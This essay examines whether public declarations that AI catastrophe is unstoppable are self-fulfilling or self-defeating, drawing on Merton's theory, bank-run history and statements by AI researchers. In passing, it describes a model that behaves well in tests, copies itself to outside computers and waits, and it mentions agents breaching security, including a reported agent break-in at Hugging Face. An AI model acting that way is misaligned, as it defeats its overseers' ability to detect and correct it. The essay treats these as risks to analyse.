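# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies in declarations that AI catastrophe is unstoppable

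## What it means to declare that AI catastrophe can no longer be stopped

A declaration of unstoppability is a public claim that a catastrophe from artificial intelligence will happen no matter what anyone does now. It is stronger than a claim that catastrophe is likely, since people can often prevent a likely disaster. It also differs from an eclipse forecast, because it concerns the conduct of the people who hear it and may change what they do. The sociologist Robert Merton, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and the financier George Soros developed theories of predictions that affect their own outcomes.

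People who hear such a declaration can respond with demobilization or countermobilization. In demobilization, they come to believe that effort is useless and do less to prevent the catastrophe, which helps the declaration come true. For example, a researcher might leave the field, or a legislator might let a safety bill drop. In countermobilization, the prediction provokes them into doing more to prevent the catastrophe, and enough of this would make the declaration false.

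### Loss of control

Nearly all of these claims rest on the idea of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment by an international panel of experts, reserves the term for cases in which nobody controls one or more AI systems anymore and people could regain control only at enormous cost, if at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which bases an emergency response scheme on that definition, adds that even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction. People might survive but indefinitely lack any say in their future. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models uses a broader definition, which requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company that could not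 switch off one misbehaving model for an afternoon would arguably have lost control in the European sense, but not in the Safety Report's.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes cases in which people passively cede control from cases in which AI systems actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. Either way, control could be lost for good before any visible disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have already found models that can distinguish tests from real use. A more capable model with unwanted goals might behave well in every test, copy itself to computers that its developer does not run, and wait. Its overseers would see good results and nobody would have been harmed, but switching off the developer's machines would no longer solve the problem. Passive ceding would be even harder to notice, because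 firms and governments would hand over one decision after another until taking them back became too disruptive. So a person can believe that control has gone for good while daily life continues as before. The Safety Report judged in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that decisions made then would affect whether later systems did.

### Five kinds of statement

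Public statements about AI catastrophe fall into five kinds, which differ in what they leave for people to do:

1. A risk estimate puts a probability on catastrophe.
2. A conditional warning states what will follow if people do a certain thing.
3. A report of a process under way describes control as slipping now.
4. A race claim holds that nobody can halt the technology, or the competition to build it.
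5. A declaration of unstoppability holds that nobody can avert the catastrophe itself.

The best-known risk estimate of 2026 came in early September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, writing on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*). He put his own figure at ">10% within the next decade". Even a much higher estimate is not a declaration that catastrophe is unstoppable. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, October 2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die". He said in the same sentence that human actions over the next two to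 ten years would decide the outcome, and he went on to argue for a pause in development.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional warning. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* explained that "it" means superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, and that the claim covers building it under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. Critics dispute whether the conditional is true. A review in Lawfare called it unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. But even a reader who fully accepts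 the conditional can conclude, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that nobody should build superintelligence.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, has described the loss of control as a process under way. On 15 September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, in an interview that The Korea Times ran as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In the one full sentence in which AFP quoted the phrase, Bengio attributed it to companies, saying there was a reason that they were saying "this is going too fast, that we're losing control". He evidently agreed with them, and he said the central danger was AI agents that can get past security barriers. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But "losing control" implies that people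 still have some, and Bengio went on to call for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards modelled on nuclear arms control. He expressed optimism that people could still steer the outcome. The day after the interview, his nonprofit LawZero, which aims to build trustworthy AI, received 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany.

Yudkowsky gave a good example of a race claim on 1 April 2022. He wrote that if the laboratories DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, "that would just mean Facebook AI Research destroyed the world a year(?) later." On this view, restraint by any one or two developers would only delay catastrophe briefly. The sentence comes from a longer text that is also the most famous candidate for a declaration that catastrophe is unstoppable.

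### "Death With Dignity"

Yudkowsky titled that text "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem," he wrote in its summary, or even try very hard, and since survival was "unattainable", people should turn to helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that the proposals of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had no chance of working in time. Chris Olah's research into the inner workings of neural networks would, in his view, at best let someone warn a company's managers that a system might be planning to deceive them. Yudkowsky predicted that the managers would carry on regardless, telling themselves that the warning was uncertain, that rivals were close behind, and that if the gloomy prophecies were true "there's nothing anybody can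 do about it anyways". In this scenario, the belief that catastrophe is unstoppable is one of the reasons nobody stops it.

What Yudkowsky asked of readers is harder to reconcile with the summary, because his measure of dignity presupposes that survival remains possible, however improbable he thought it. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If *s* is the probability of survival, the log odds in bits are log₂(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and anyone who adds one bit has earned one point of dignity. Raising *s* from 0.1% to 0.2% adds almost exactly one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky joked about projects that double the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", but those zeros are rounded. If the probability were exactly zero, the log odds would be minus infinity and doubling it would achieve nothing.

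His practical advice follows from measuring dignity in log odds of survival. He answered "Don't be ridiculous" to the question of whether dying with dignity meant accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless battle, and asked how that would raise the log odds. He wanted people to continue research that might produce a stronger warning, and to try alignment schemes even at odds of one in a thousand. He also wanted them to speak plainly about the danger without lying to keep spirits up, and told them not to stake everything on a clever plan by pretending it would work. If his picture of the world turned out to be wrong in some favourable way, people who had kept working on the assumption that it was right could take advantage of the surprise. He said that enough dignity could "in principle" add up to survival, but told readers not to count on it.

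The date makes it easy to suspect that Yudkowsky was joking, and he played on that suspicion in a closing exchange. A MIRI staff member later explained, with the approval of Yudkowsky and Soares, that the title and that exchange were the joke, that the rest was sincere, and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Even so, the text contains a small case of demobilization. Yudkowsky reported that he had fought hardest when the odds seemed near even, and that he was now "trying a little less hard". This is partly explained by arithmetic, though he also mentioned burnout. One bit of progress, which doubles the odds of survival, adds about 17 percentage points when the chance is 50%, but only a tenth of a point when it is 0.1%. People may therefore reduce their effort because they believe it will achieve very little, even if they don't think it is useless.

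Yudkowsky despaired in 2022 because he believed that nobody would solve alignment in time and that somebody would build the dangerous system anyway. MIRI later kept the first belief but held the second less firmly. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut AI development down, using force against a rogue data centre if necessary. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that public communication and policy had become its top priority. It had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier development for a very long time (MIRI, 2024).

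### What Soares said time had run out for

That change of strategy is the context for a remark by Soares, MIRI's president, that sounds like a declaration of unstoppability. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, The Atlantic, 21 August 2025) reported that people worried about AI extinction were drifting towards "a sort of fatalism". As evidence, Wong quoted Soares saying "We've run out of time" and added, in his own words, "to implement sufficient technological safeguards". If Wong completed the thought correctly, Soares meant that it was too late to make advanced AI safe by technical means, but not too late to decline to build it. Soares also told him that talk of seat belts is silly when you are driving towards a cliff, an analogy that leaves open the option of stopping. He said that he now cared more about "awareness raising" than about research.

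His other statements from those weeks support the narrower reading. In a September caption for an NPR story, NHPR (2025) reported Soares as saying that time "is running out" to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. That statement differs in both tense and task. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries should band together to prevent superintelligence. On the book's website, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares explained that he spoke so bluntly to mobilize a response quickly, because otherwise "it's plausible that we won't get a chance to respond at all".

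Unqualified declarations that AI catastrophe can no longer be stopped are rare, even among the many warnings of 2026. The starkest texts of that autumn tend to end in a demand. Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026), for instance, describes humanity as handing executive control of finance, warfare and medicine to algorithms, and its title calls for AI to be stopped. Perhaps the closest example of such a declaration is an undated forum comment by a pseudonymous user, random developer, who expects that even after a halt, humanity would eventually build a superintelligence and lose control of it. The commenter still supports a halt because it could delay the catastrophe. Ten more years for some eight billion people would add up to 80 billion years of human life, which "seems worth fighting for".

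### Which statements deny that effort matters

Let P(C | *a*) be the probability of catastrophe if people take course of action *a*. Effort to prevent catastrophe matters when this probability differs between the available courses. A risk estimate averages over the courses people might take. For example, Irving's 50% would fit a 5% risk with a pause and a 95% risk without one, if each were equally probable (the 5% and 95% are invented to show the arithmetic). A conditional warning gives the probability for only one course, building superintelligence. A report such as Bengio's describes the present and doesn't assign a probability to any future course.

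A declaration of unstoppability sets P(C | *a*) close to 1 for every course of action *a*, so nothing anyone does would make a difference, except perhaps to timing or self-respect. A race claim is weaker. It rules out only the courses of action in which nobody builds the technology, so campaigning for a halt would be pointless, but work on making the technology safe may still be worthwhile. Only these two kinds of statement imply that people's effort, or a large part of it, is wasted.

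They also combine with the other kinds, and I suspect much of the confusion starts there.

 

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Combined with the claim that someone will build it whatever anybody does, this warning implies that everyone dies whatever anybody does. A listener who already believes that nobody can stop the race will therefore hear their book as a declaration that catastrophe is unstoppable, even though its fourteenth chapter is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope". *AI Ethics*, from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, comes close to this position. It declines to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but expresses less optimism than Yudkowsky and Soares that people could change course.

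Journalists add to the confusion when they condense what researchers say. Soares had told the Atlantic that he was not saving for a pension because "I just don't expect the world to be around", which is a personal expectation. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, which retold the Atlantic interviews for Futurism, said researchers assume that AI "has guaranteed the downfall of humanity". Outsiders can also interpret probabilities differently from researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology, whereas outsiders take it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for the next generation of aircraft. A warning without instructions is also easy to take for a claim that nothing can be done. The headline above Forlini's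 *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the essential question of what people were supposed to do.

Some critics find this confusion useful. Wong reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used the phrase "doomer cult" for people who wanted regulation and feared job losses. People who campaign for regulation plainly think it could work. Those who accept the label "doomer" do not always sound resigned either. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish responded to signs that human-level AI was further off than he had thought by saying, "Thank God we have more time."

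Still, readers took the 2022 post in different ways. One commenter called its attitude "tantamount to giving up". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the grim premises for the sake of argument and called the framing "demotivating and depressing". Another reader wrote that the post had helped convince them to start working on alignment, because they could no longer expect the experts to save the world. Do declarations that catastrophe is unstoppable lead people to give up, or to resist?

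## Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, and when the label fits

The claim that despair about a catastrophe helps to cause it has the form of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term Merton introduced in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He started from what he called the Thomas theorem, a sentence by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." People respond to what they think a situation means as well as to the facts, so a mistaken belief can have real effects. Merton was interested in the narrower set of cases in which those effects make the mistaken belief come true.

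His main example is an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing under its president, Cartwright Millingville. One Wednesday two dozen factory workers queue at the tellers' windows, although their employers don't usually pay them until Saturday. They have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. No bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so as the queue grows, the people at the back are more likely to lose their money. More people hurry to join, and within two days their withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

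Merton gave the example of a student who is sure he will fail an examination, worries instead of studying, and does badly. In another of his examples, two governments that think war between them is "inevitable" treat each other's precautions as threats and pile up weapons, which helps to bring the war about. Each case begins with "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in a new way that makes the false idea true.

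Once a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true, the original mistake looks like foresight. Whoever started the rumour about Millingville's bank can point out that the bank closed, and Merton expected that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". He called the result a "reign of error".

Most of the essay is about race in America. White trade unionists excluded black workers because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left many black workers with few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes. Some took those jobs, and the unionists felt vindicated. Merton's rough test of whether the exclusion or the strikebreaking came first was to look at industries where unions had since admitted black workers. Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in those industries.

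### Biggs's stricter definition

People now use Merton's phrase for almost any belief that has consequences. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, restricted it to a particular causal sequence:

1. X believes that Y is *p*.
2. X therefore does *b*.
3. Because X does *b*, Y becomes *p*.

For example, a teacher (X) believes that a pupil (Y) is gifted (*p*) and gives her harder work and more encouragement (*b*), and she excels as a result. To check that the belief led to the result, Biggs asks whether the teacher would have taught her differently if he had thought her mediocre, and whether she would then have done poorly. If she would have excelled anyway, the teacher was simply a good judge of talent.

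A supposed case fails this test if the belief did not cause the behaviour. Biggs suspects that white Americans' belief in black intellectual inferiority was largely a rationalisation of hatred and fear. If so, correcting the belief would not have produced equal schools, and Merton's term does not apply. Anyone who profits from building AI and says it is unstoppable may likewise be rationalising what they would do anyway.

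A case can also fail because Y never really becomes *p*. A teacher who expects brilliance may see it in an ordinary essay and mark the essay generously. Biggs classes this as confirmation bias, since only the teacher's perception has changed. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, count the generous mark as self-fulfilment if the prediction was about the mark, because the prediction changed it. The disagreement matters for AI because the definition of loss of control varies widely. Somebody who expects control to slip away could come to describe every misbehaving model as a loss of control. Recorded losses would then rise even though people had as much control as before.

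Merton required the belief to be false initially. Biggs changed this to "false or arbitrary", because sometimes no settled fact makes the belief true or false beforehand. Suppose police attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, and the crowd fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was already violent, so an easier test is whether it would have dispersed peacefully had the police held back. If so, the police's belief was arbitrary, in the sense that a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

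An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used predictions that were almost purely arbitrary. In a game, 201 people chose repeatedly between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choices. For some players the AI always predicted two boxes, and those players gradually took two more often. Mainly because of them, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its policy never changed. An observer who saw only the scores might have concluded that the AI was learning to predict people better. The effect is modest, and choosing boxes is very different from despairing of civilisation, but the experiment shows that a prediction can become more accurate without containing any information about the person it concerns.

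"Arbitrary" is often a better word than "false" for declarations about AI. Whether people keep control over AI depends partly on what they do next, so in many cases the claim that they won't is neither true nor false independently of how they respond to it.

Biggs's last requirement is that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause. Depositors think the bank failed because it was unsound, when it failed because they withdrew their money. This requirement distinguishes self-fulfilling prophecies from conventions such as driving on the left. British drivers keep left because they expect each other to, and the expectation sustains itself, but they all understand this and switch sides without difficulty in France.

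### How "control is lost" could come true

*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, warns that if people widely trusted a bleak forecast, it could produce "collective resignation" and so come true. In Biggs's terms, the sequence would be:

1. Researchers, legislators, officials and company managers believe that people have lost control over AI for good.
2. They therefore stop doing the things that would preserve control. Researchers leave work on oversight, legislators drop safety bills, officials stop negotiating, and managers cut monitoring that they now think pointless.
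3. Because they stop, people lose control over AI for good.

As in a bank run, people who act on the belief could spread it to others. When respected researchers resign, their colleagues may take it as evidence that the work was hopeless, and those who remain are less likely to succeed without them.

The incentives, however, differ from those in a bank run, which Biggs explains partly by the consequences of being wrong. Withdrawing your savings from a sound bank is a minor nuisance, whereas leaving them in an unsound one could cost you everything, so it makes sense to withdraw them on a weak rumour. For someone deciding whether to keep working on AI safety, quitting is the worse mistake. Carrying on after control has gone wastes some years of effort, but giving up when it hasn't could contribute to a catastrophe. A weak rumour should therefore not be enough to make a person who cares about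 the outcome quit. But the person who carries on bears the whole burden of the effort and shares the benefit with everyone on Earth, which makes quitting more tempting than this comparison suggests.

A careful claim by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, shows how easily a misunderstanding could start a self-fulfilling prophecy. In July 2026, Gardels reported in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that Russell sees a less visible threshold before the loss of control, which people cross when they have less time left before losing control than they need to learn how to keep it. Russell said that most of the people he talks to think we have already crossed it.

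Both of those times depend on what people do. Suppose loss of control is eight years away and a solution ten (the figures are invented). A three-year halt in development would move the loss to eleven years away, and if safety research continued during the halt, the solution would arrive first. But if researchers took Russell's remark to mean that everything was over and left the field, the solution might take fifteen years, and the gap that made them despair would grow from two years to seven. Russell himself did not treat the threshold as final, and said humans might coexist with advanced AI indefinitely if people worked out how to design it safely from the beginning.

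He also gave a reason to doubt that despair is the main cause of the harm. He said people at AI companies admit that they don't know how to solve the control problem and aren't really working on it, because they have to release the next model before their competitors. If competition explains their neglect, they would neglect the problem just as much even if they were hopeful about it, and the second step of the sequence would happen without the first. Their belief that rivals will never stop may well sustain itself, but it is about the race, not about whether control has been lost.

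Merton's mechanism has more room to operate when people cede control to AI gradually, because that requires many people to acquiesce. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two well-known scenarios of this kind, in which society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, for leaving out how people would interpret what was happening to them. Citing Thomas and Merton, he argues that responses to AI will depend on the meaning people give it as well as on its objective effects, and he expects conflict and resistance that the scenarios ignore. His criticism also applies if people resign themselves, because a society that did not resist would also have interpreted its situation, as one in which resistance was useless.

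### Three histories with the same ending

Suppose that someone declares in 2026 that control over AI has gone for good, and that by 2036 it plainly has. At least three different histories could lie behind this:

| What happened | Could people still have kept control in 2026? | Would they have lost it even if nobody had believed the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration caused the loss | Yes | No |
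| The declaration was true all along | No | Yes |
| The declaration was false, but other causes led to the loss | Yes | Yes |

A declaration was self-fulfilling only if it caused the loss. But in all three histories, the speaker can claim to have been right, and critics can blame the speaker's pessimism.

Banks illustrate the difference. A rumour may start a run that ruins a sound bank. It may also start a run on a bank that has already lost its depositors' money on bad loans, in which case the run only hastens the bank's failure. Or depositors may ignore a false rumour about a sound bank, which then fails two years later because drought has bankrupted the farmers who borrowed from it.

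Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, use a simple model to show when a run can be the true cause of a bank's failure. A bank owes its depositors *D* and holds cash *C* and loans *L*. The loans will pay back *θL*, where *θ* measures their quality. If nobody runs, the bank can repay everyone if *θL* is at least *D* − *C*. A run forces the bank to close, and the loans then lose a fraction *ρ* of their value, leaving (1 − *ρ*)*θL*, because outsiders are worse at collecting them. With *D* = 90, *C* = 10, *L* = 90 and *ρ* = 20%, the bank fails with or without a run if *θ* is below 0.89, and can repay everyone even after a run if *θ* is above 1.11. The bank's survival depends on what depositors believe only when *θ* is between those values.

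If AI resembles this, declarations of unstoppability can do damage only when catastrophe is moderately hard to prevent. Despair changes nothing if the problem is hopeless, and robust safeguards will survive some people's despair. Anyone who sincerely declares catastrophe unstoppable must therefore think the declaration cannot make it more likely. A critic who accuses the speaker of causing the catastrophe must assume it was avoidable, which the speaker denies. They cannot settle their dispute about the effects of such talk without taking some view of how hard the problem is.

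Historians of banking have checked how often runs caused bank failures, and their findings fit poorly with Merton's parable of a solvent bank ruined by a run. Biggs found little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, which he identifies as the parable's setting. Correia and his co-authors estimate that before federal deposit insurance, only 8% of failures involved a run on a solvent bank if closing a bank destroyed none of its value, and 22% if closure destroyed a fifth of its value. They regard both assumptions as extreme. On average, the assets of failed banks covered only 75% of what the banks owed.

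The same economists tested rumours more directly in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026). They used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. They picked out 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion unrelated to the bank's condition or the economy. These are the nearest real equivalents to Merton's Black Wednesday. Only 11% ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Healthy banks also suffered runs, but they usually survived by borrowing from other banks, raising money from their owners, or suspending withdrawals until the panic passed.

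These percentages can't be applied to AI, because there is no century of AI failures to count. But they do show that observers tend to overestimate the role of self-fulfilling prophecies, since a queue in the street is easier to see than a bad loan. The collapse of the Bank of the United States in December 1930 was the country's largest bank failure up to that time. The economist Milton Friedman attributed it to a run on a "perfectly good bank", but later scholars pointed to the bank's heavy property lending and to fraud, and examiners had known of its problems well before the run.

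Climate policy has produced a similar dispute, but without the records to resolve it. Game theorists often model climate negotiations as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country gains by polluting but all of them lose when they all pollute. Kopec (2016), in *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy*, argues that the model may predict failure accurately because people believe it. Ortmann and Veit, in *Theory Roulette*, respond that the problem is underdetermination, since the same failed negotiations are compatible with competing explanations. A failed AI treaty would raise the same problem, because the diplomats' expectation of failure might have caused it or might have reflected an accurate understanding of their governments.

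### Extinction and speakers without influence

Biggs's requirement that people mistake the cause is hard to meet if the catastrophe is human extinction. Nobody would be left to conclude that the declaration had been right, or to cite the final outcome as proof, as Merton's prophet does. People could make that mistake, Merton's "reign of error", only while they were still losing control of AI.

People could still misread many events in that period. Suppose that campaigners stop lobbying for a safety bill because they think governments can't restrain AI. The bill then fails, commentators cite its failure as evidence that governments can't restrain AI, and more campaigners give up. This cycle doesn't require anyone to survive the eventual catastrophe, because people take each small defeat along the way as evidence that the next effort will fail. If people lost control permanently but survived,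 their descendants could misunderstand the cause indefinitely.

Biggs suggests testing whether an outcome depends on a misunderstanding by asking whether it would change if the participants understood the real causal sequence. Campaigners who learned that their own withdrawal had killed the bill might well go back to lobbying. But someone who already knows that quitting does some harm, and quits because one person's share of the harm is tiny, isn't making this mistake. They face an ordinary collective action problem, and explaining Merton to them would not help.

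Whether a declaration is to blame for a catastrophe depends partly on whether the catastrophe would have happened without it. Suppose four companies are each about to lose control of a dangerous system, and any one failure would be enough for catastrophe. A blogger's declaration persuades the safety team at one company to resign, and its system escapes first. The blogger may have affected which company caused the catastrophe and when, but not whether it happened, so the declaration was not self-fulfilling by Biggs's counterfactual test. In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed that Facebook would destroy the world if DeepMind and Anthropic held back. If he was right, almost nobody's words could pass the test.

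Most declarations fail at an earlier stage. King and Mertens point out that a prediction has no effect until someone treats it as credible and acts on it, in a setting that is sensitive to the action. Merton made a similar point about Richard Nixon, who said in his 1971 budget message that he was counting on his optimistic economic forecast to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Brandmayr (2023), in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, quotes Merton's 1998 reply that this happens "only when the prophet has acquired widespread credibility". If even a president needs that credibility for his forecast to fulfil itself, a pseudonymous forum commenter is unlikely to bring about human extinction by predicting it.

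Still, a belief can matter even if no single statement of it does. A bank run can ruin a bank even though no single depositor's withdrawal would. If thousands of capable people believe that AI catastrophe is unstoppable, their shared belief might pass the counterfactual test even if each declaration that spread it fails. Critics therefore have a better case against the shared belief than against most of the individuals who contribute to it. The exceptions would be speakers whom legislators or researchers trust enough to change their plans because of what they say.

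### What deposit insurance did, and what could do the same for AI

Merton held that a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people abandon the initial definition of the situation. He did not think telling them they were wrong would be enough. Teachers often shared the prejudices that reformers wanted them to correct, and he asked how long a schoolteacher in Alabama would keep her job if she tried to correct them. He thought education could help, but that real change had to come from institutions.

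Merton's model was federal deposit insurance. By his figures, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after Congress set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Depositors who will get their money back even if their bank fails have no reason to care whether the rumour is true, so insurance worked without requiring them to become better informed or less excitable.

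Later research supports Merton's account of bank runs more than his account of bank failures. Correia and colleagues found that before deposit insurance, the average failing bank lost 14% of its deposits shortly before it failed, compared with only about 2% after insurance was introduced. But most failed banks were insolvent anyway, so calmer depositors could not have saved them. The Richmond Fed's *Bank Failures* concludes that insurance and emergency lending cannot prevent crises on their own, and that banks also need enough capital and sound risk management.

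An equivalent for AI would have to make it sensible for people to keep trying whether or not they believe everyone else will. One possibility is an agreement between AI companies to stop, which governments would broker or impose. In the podcast interview that Gardels quotes, Russell said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else agreed to. Russell thought they were signalling to governments to arrange this. If governments could verify and enforce the agreement, a company that stopped would no longer have to trust its rivals, much as an insured depositor doesn't have to trust the other people in the queue. On a smaller scale, a law requiring companies to monitor their models would bind managers whether or not they had given up hope.

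The comparison has limits. An insurer can repay lost savings, but nobody could compensate humanity for a permanent loss of control, so the institution would have to prevent that loss. AI also needs an equivalent of a bank's capital, either methods of control that work or a halt that lasts. If neither is achievable, restoring people's confidence would be like keeping an insolvent bank open.

The institution might also be hard to create while people expect it to fail. One chief executive told Russell that governments would not intervene effectively until there had been a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He may be right, but believing this gives executives less reason to press for an agreement beforehand and officials less reason to draft one.

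### A charge that both sides can make

Merton wrote his essay to oppose racial discrimination, but within a few years people who wanted to slow desegregation were also using his concept. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and then asked for arguments about whether to integrate them at once or gradually. Brandmayr describes how experts on opposite sides used Merton's theory.

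Lewis Killian, a sociologist working for Florida's attorney general, surveyed local officials. More than three-quarters of the police and other peace officers expected violence if schools desegregated, and half doubted that they could contain it. Killian argued that this prediction could fulfil itself, because officers who expected to fail would not try wholeheartedly to keep order. He took this as a reason to desegregate gradually. Norman Rosenberg, an expert on polling, replied for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which had fought the case. He thought that many of the officials were expressing hostility to integration more than predicting anything. He saw Killian's own survey as the dangerous prophecy, because if judges believed it, they would delay desegregation and give its opponents what they wanted. Merton had signed a statement in 1952 that favoured simultaneous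 change with firm enforcement.

The Court ordered desegregation "with all deliberate speed", which many people, including Killian, took to mean gradually. Killian later said that Florida had remained peaceful, so no one could know whether the officers' prediction would have come true under a faster policy.

The charge is just as flexible in arguments about AI and climate. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) calls MIRI's account of AI "explicitly fatalistic", although MIRI asks for a global off-switch and says that catastrophe will follow unless people intervene. The study also finds a belief in inevitability in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects markets to drive technology forward. In climate policy, Kopec directs the charge at pessimistic modellers. A 2019 article in Regulation, the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, directs it at climate scientists, saying their dire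 warnings could help bring about the disaster they describe. An AI company could use the same reasoning to ask its critics to be quiet, and the critics could use it to ask the company to stop calling its products inevitable.

The accusation "You are making it come true" is therefore a causal claim and needs evidence. The accuser has to show that people heard and believed the declaration, that they did less because of it, and that what they stopped doing might have prevented the catastrophe. A gloomy tone does not establish any of this. Merton also noted in passing that some predictions are "suicidal", because they provoke the behaviour that makes them false. A mistaken accusation could do harm by silencing a warning of this kind, which might have helped prevent the catastrophe.

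## Self-defeating prophecies and warnings meant to fail

Merton's "suicidal" predictions are now usually called self-defeating prophecies, because people's reactions stop them from coming true. Merton gave them only a footnote in his 1948 essay, but his 1936 paper had discussed them further. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* observed that predictions about society often fail because publishing them adds something new to the situation. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever more miserable. The prediction helped to inspire organised labour, which slowed the process Marx had described.

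A false prediction is self-defeating only if the event would have happened had nobody heard the prediction. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that European civilisation would be wiped out in the next war, above all by air power. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor on predictions of technological doom, quotes the speech at length. European civilisation survived the war and its bombing. Baldwin was wrong because he had overestimated what bombers could do, not because anyone had abolished them in response to his speech.

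Merton took the phrase "suicidal prophecies" from the Victorian logician John Venn, who used it when discussing insurance. Suppose nine in ten English people who move to Madeira are harmed by the climate, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. An insurer could charge English people with tuberculosis the high English rate, and its sums would work out on average. But once those customers saw the insurer's mortality tables, they would ask for the cheaper tuberculosis rate. The customers left in the English group would die at a higher rate than the tables showed, so publishing the tables would make them wrong.

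Venn argued in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action* that the difficulty with predicting what people will do comes from telling them the prediction, which gives them a new motive. A forecaster who keeps the prediction private, or tells only a few friends, can still be right. Venn thought that allowing for people's reaction would not solve the problem, because they would react to the corrected forecast too.

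### Jonah at Nineveh

Venn compared the forecaster to the prophet Jonah. God sends Jonah to Nineveh, where he delivers an unconditional message, "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown." The people repent, and God spares them. Venn pointed out that if Jonah had foretold their repentance and escape, they might never have repented. To cover both outcomes, Jonah would have had to say that the city would fall unless its people changed.

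The king of Nineveh believed Jonah's threat but doubted that the sentence was final. He ordered everyone to give up violence and asked, "Who can tell if God will turn and repent?" In the Book of Jeremiah, God says explicitly that he will spare a nation he has threatened if it turns from evil. An old Jewish reading holds that Jonah's prophecy came true, because the Hebrew verb translated as "overthrown" can also mean "turned", and the people of Nineveh turned from evil.

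Jonah was furious. He complained that he had fled because he knew God was merciful, and said he would rather die. He had wanted his prophecy to come true, but God, who sent him, wanted the city to change. The prophecy's failure embarrassed Jonah but achieved what God wanted. To tell whether a warning was meant to fail, you have to know what the person who issued it was trying to achieve, and the wording may not reveal this.

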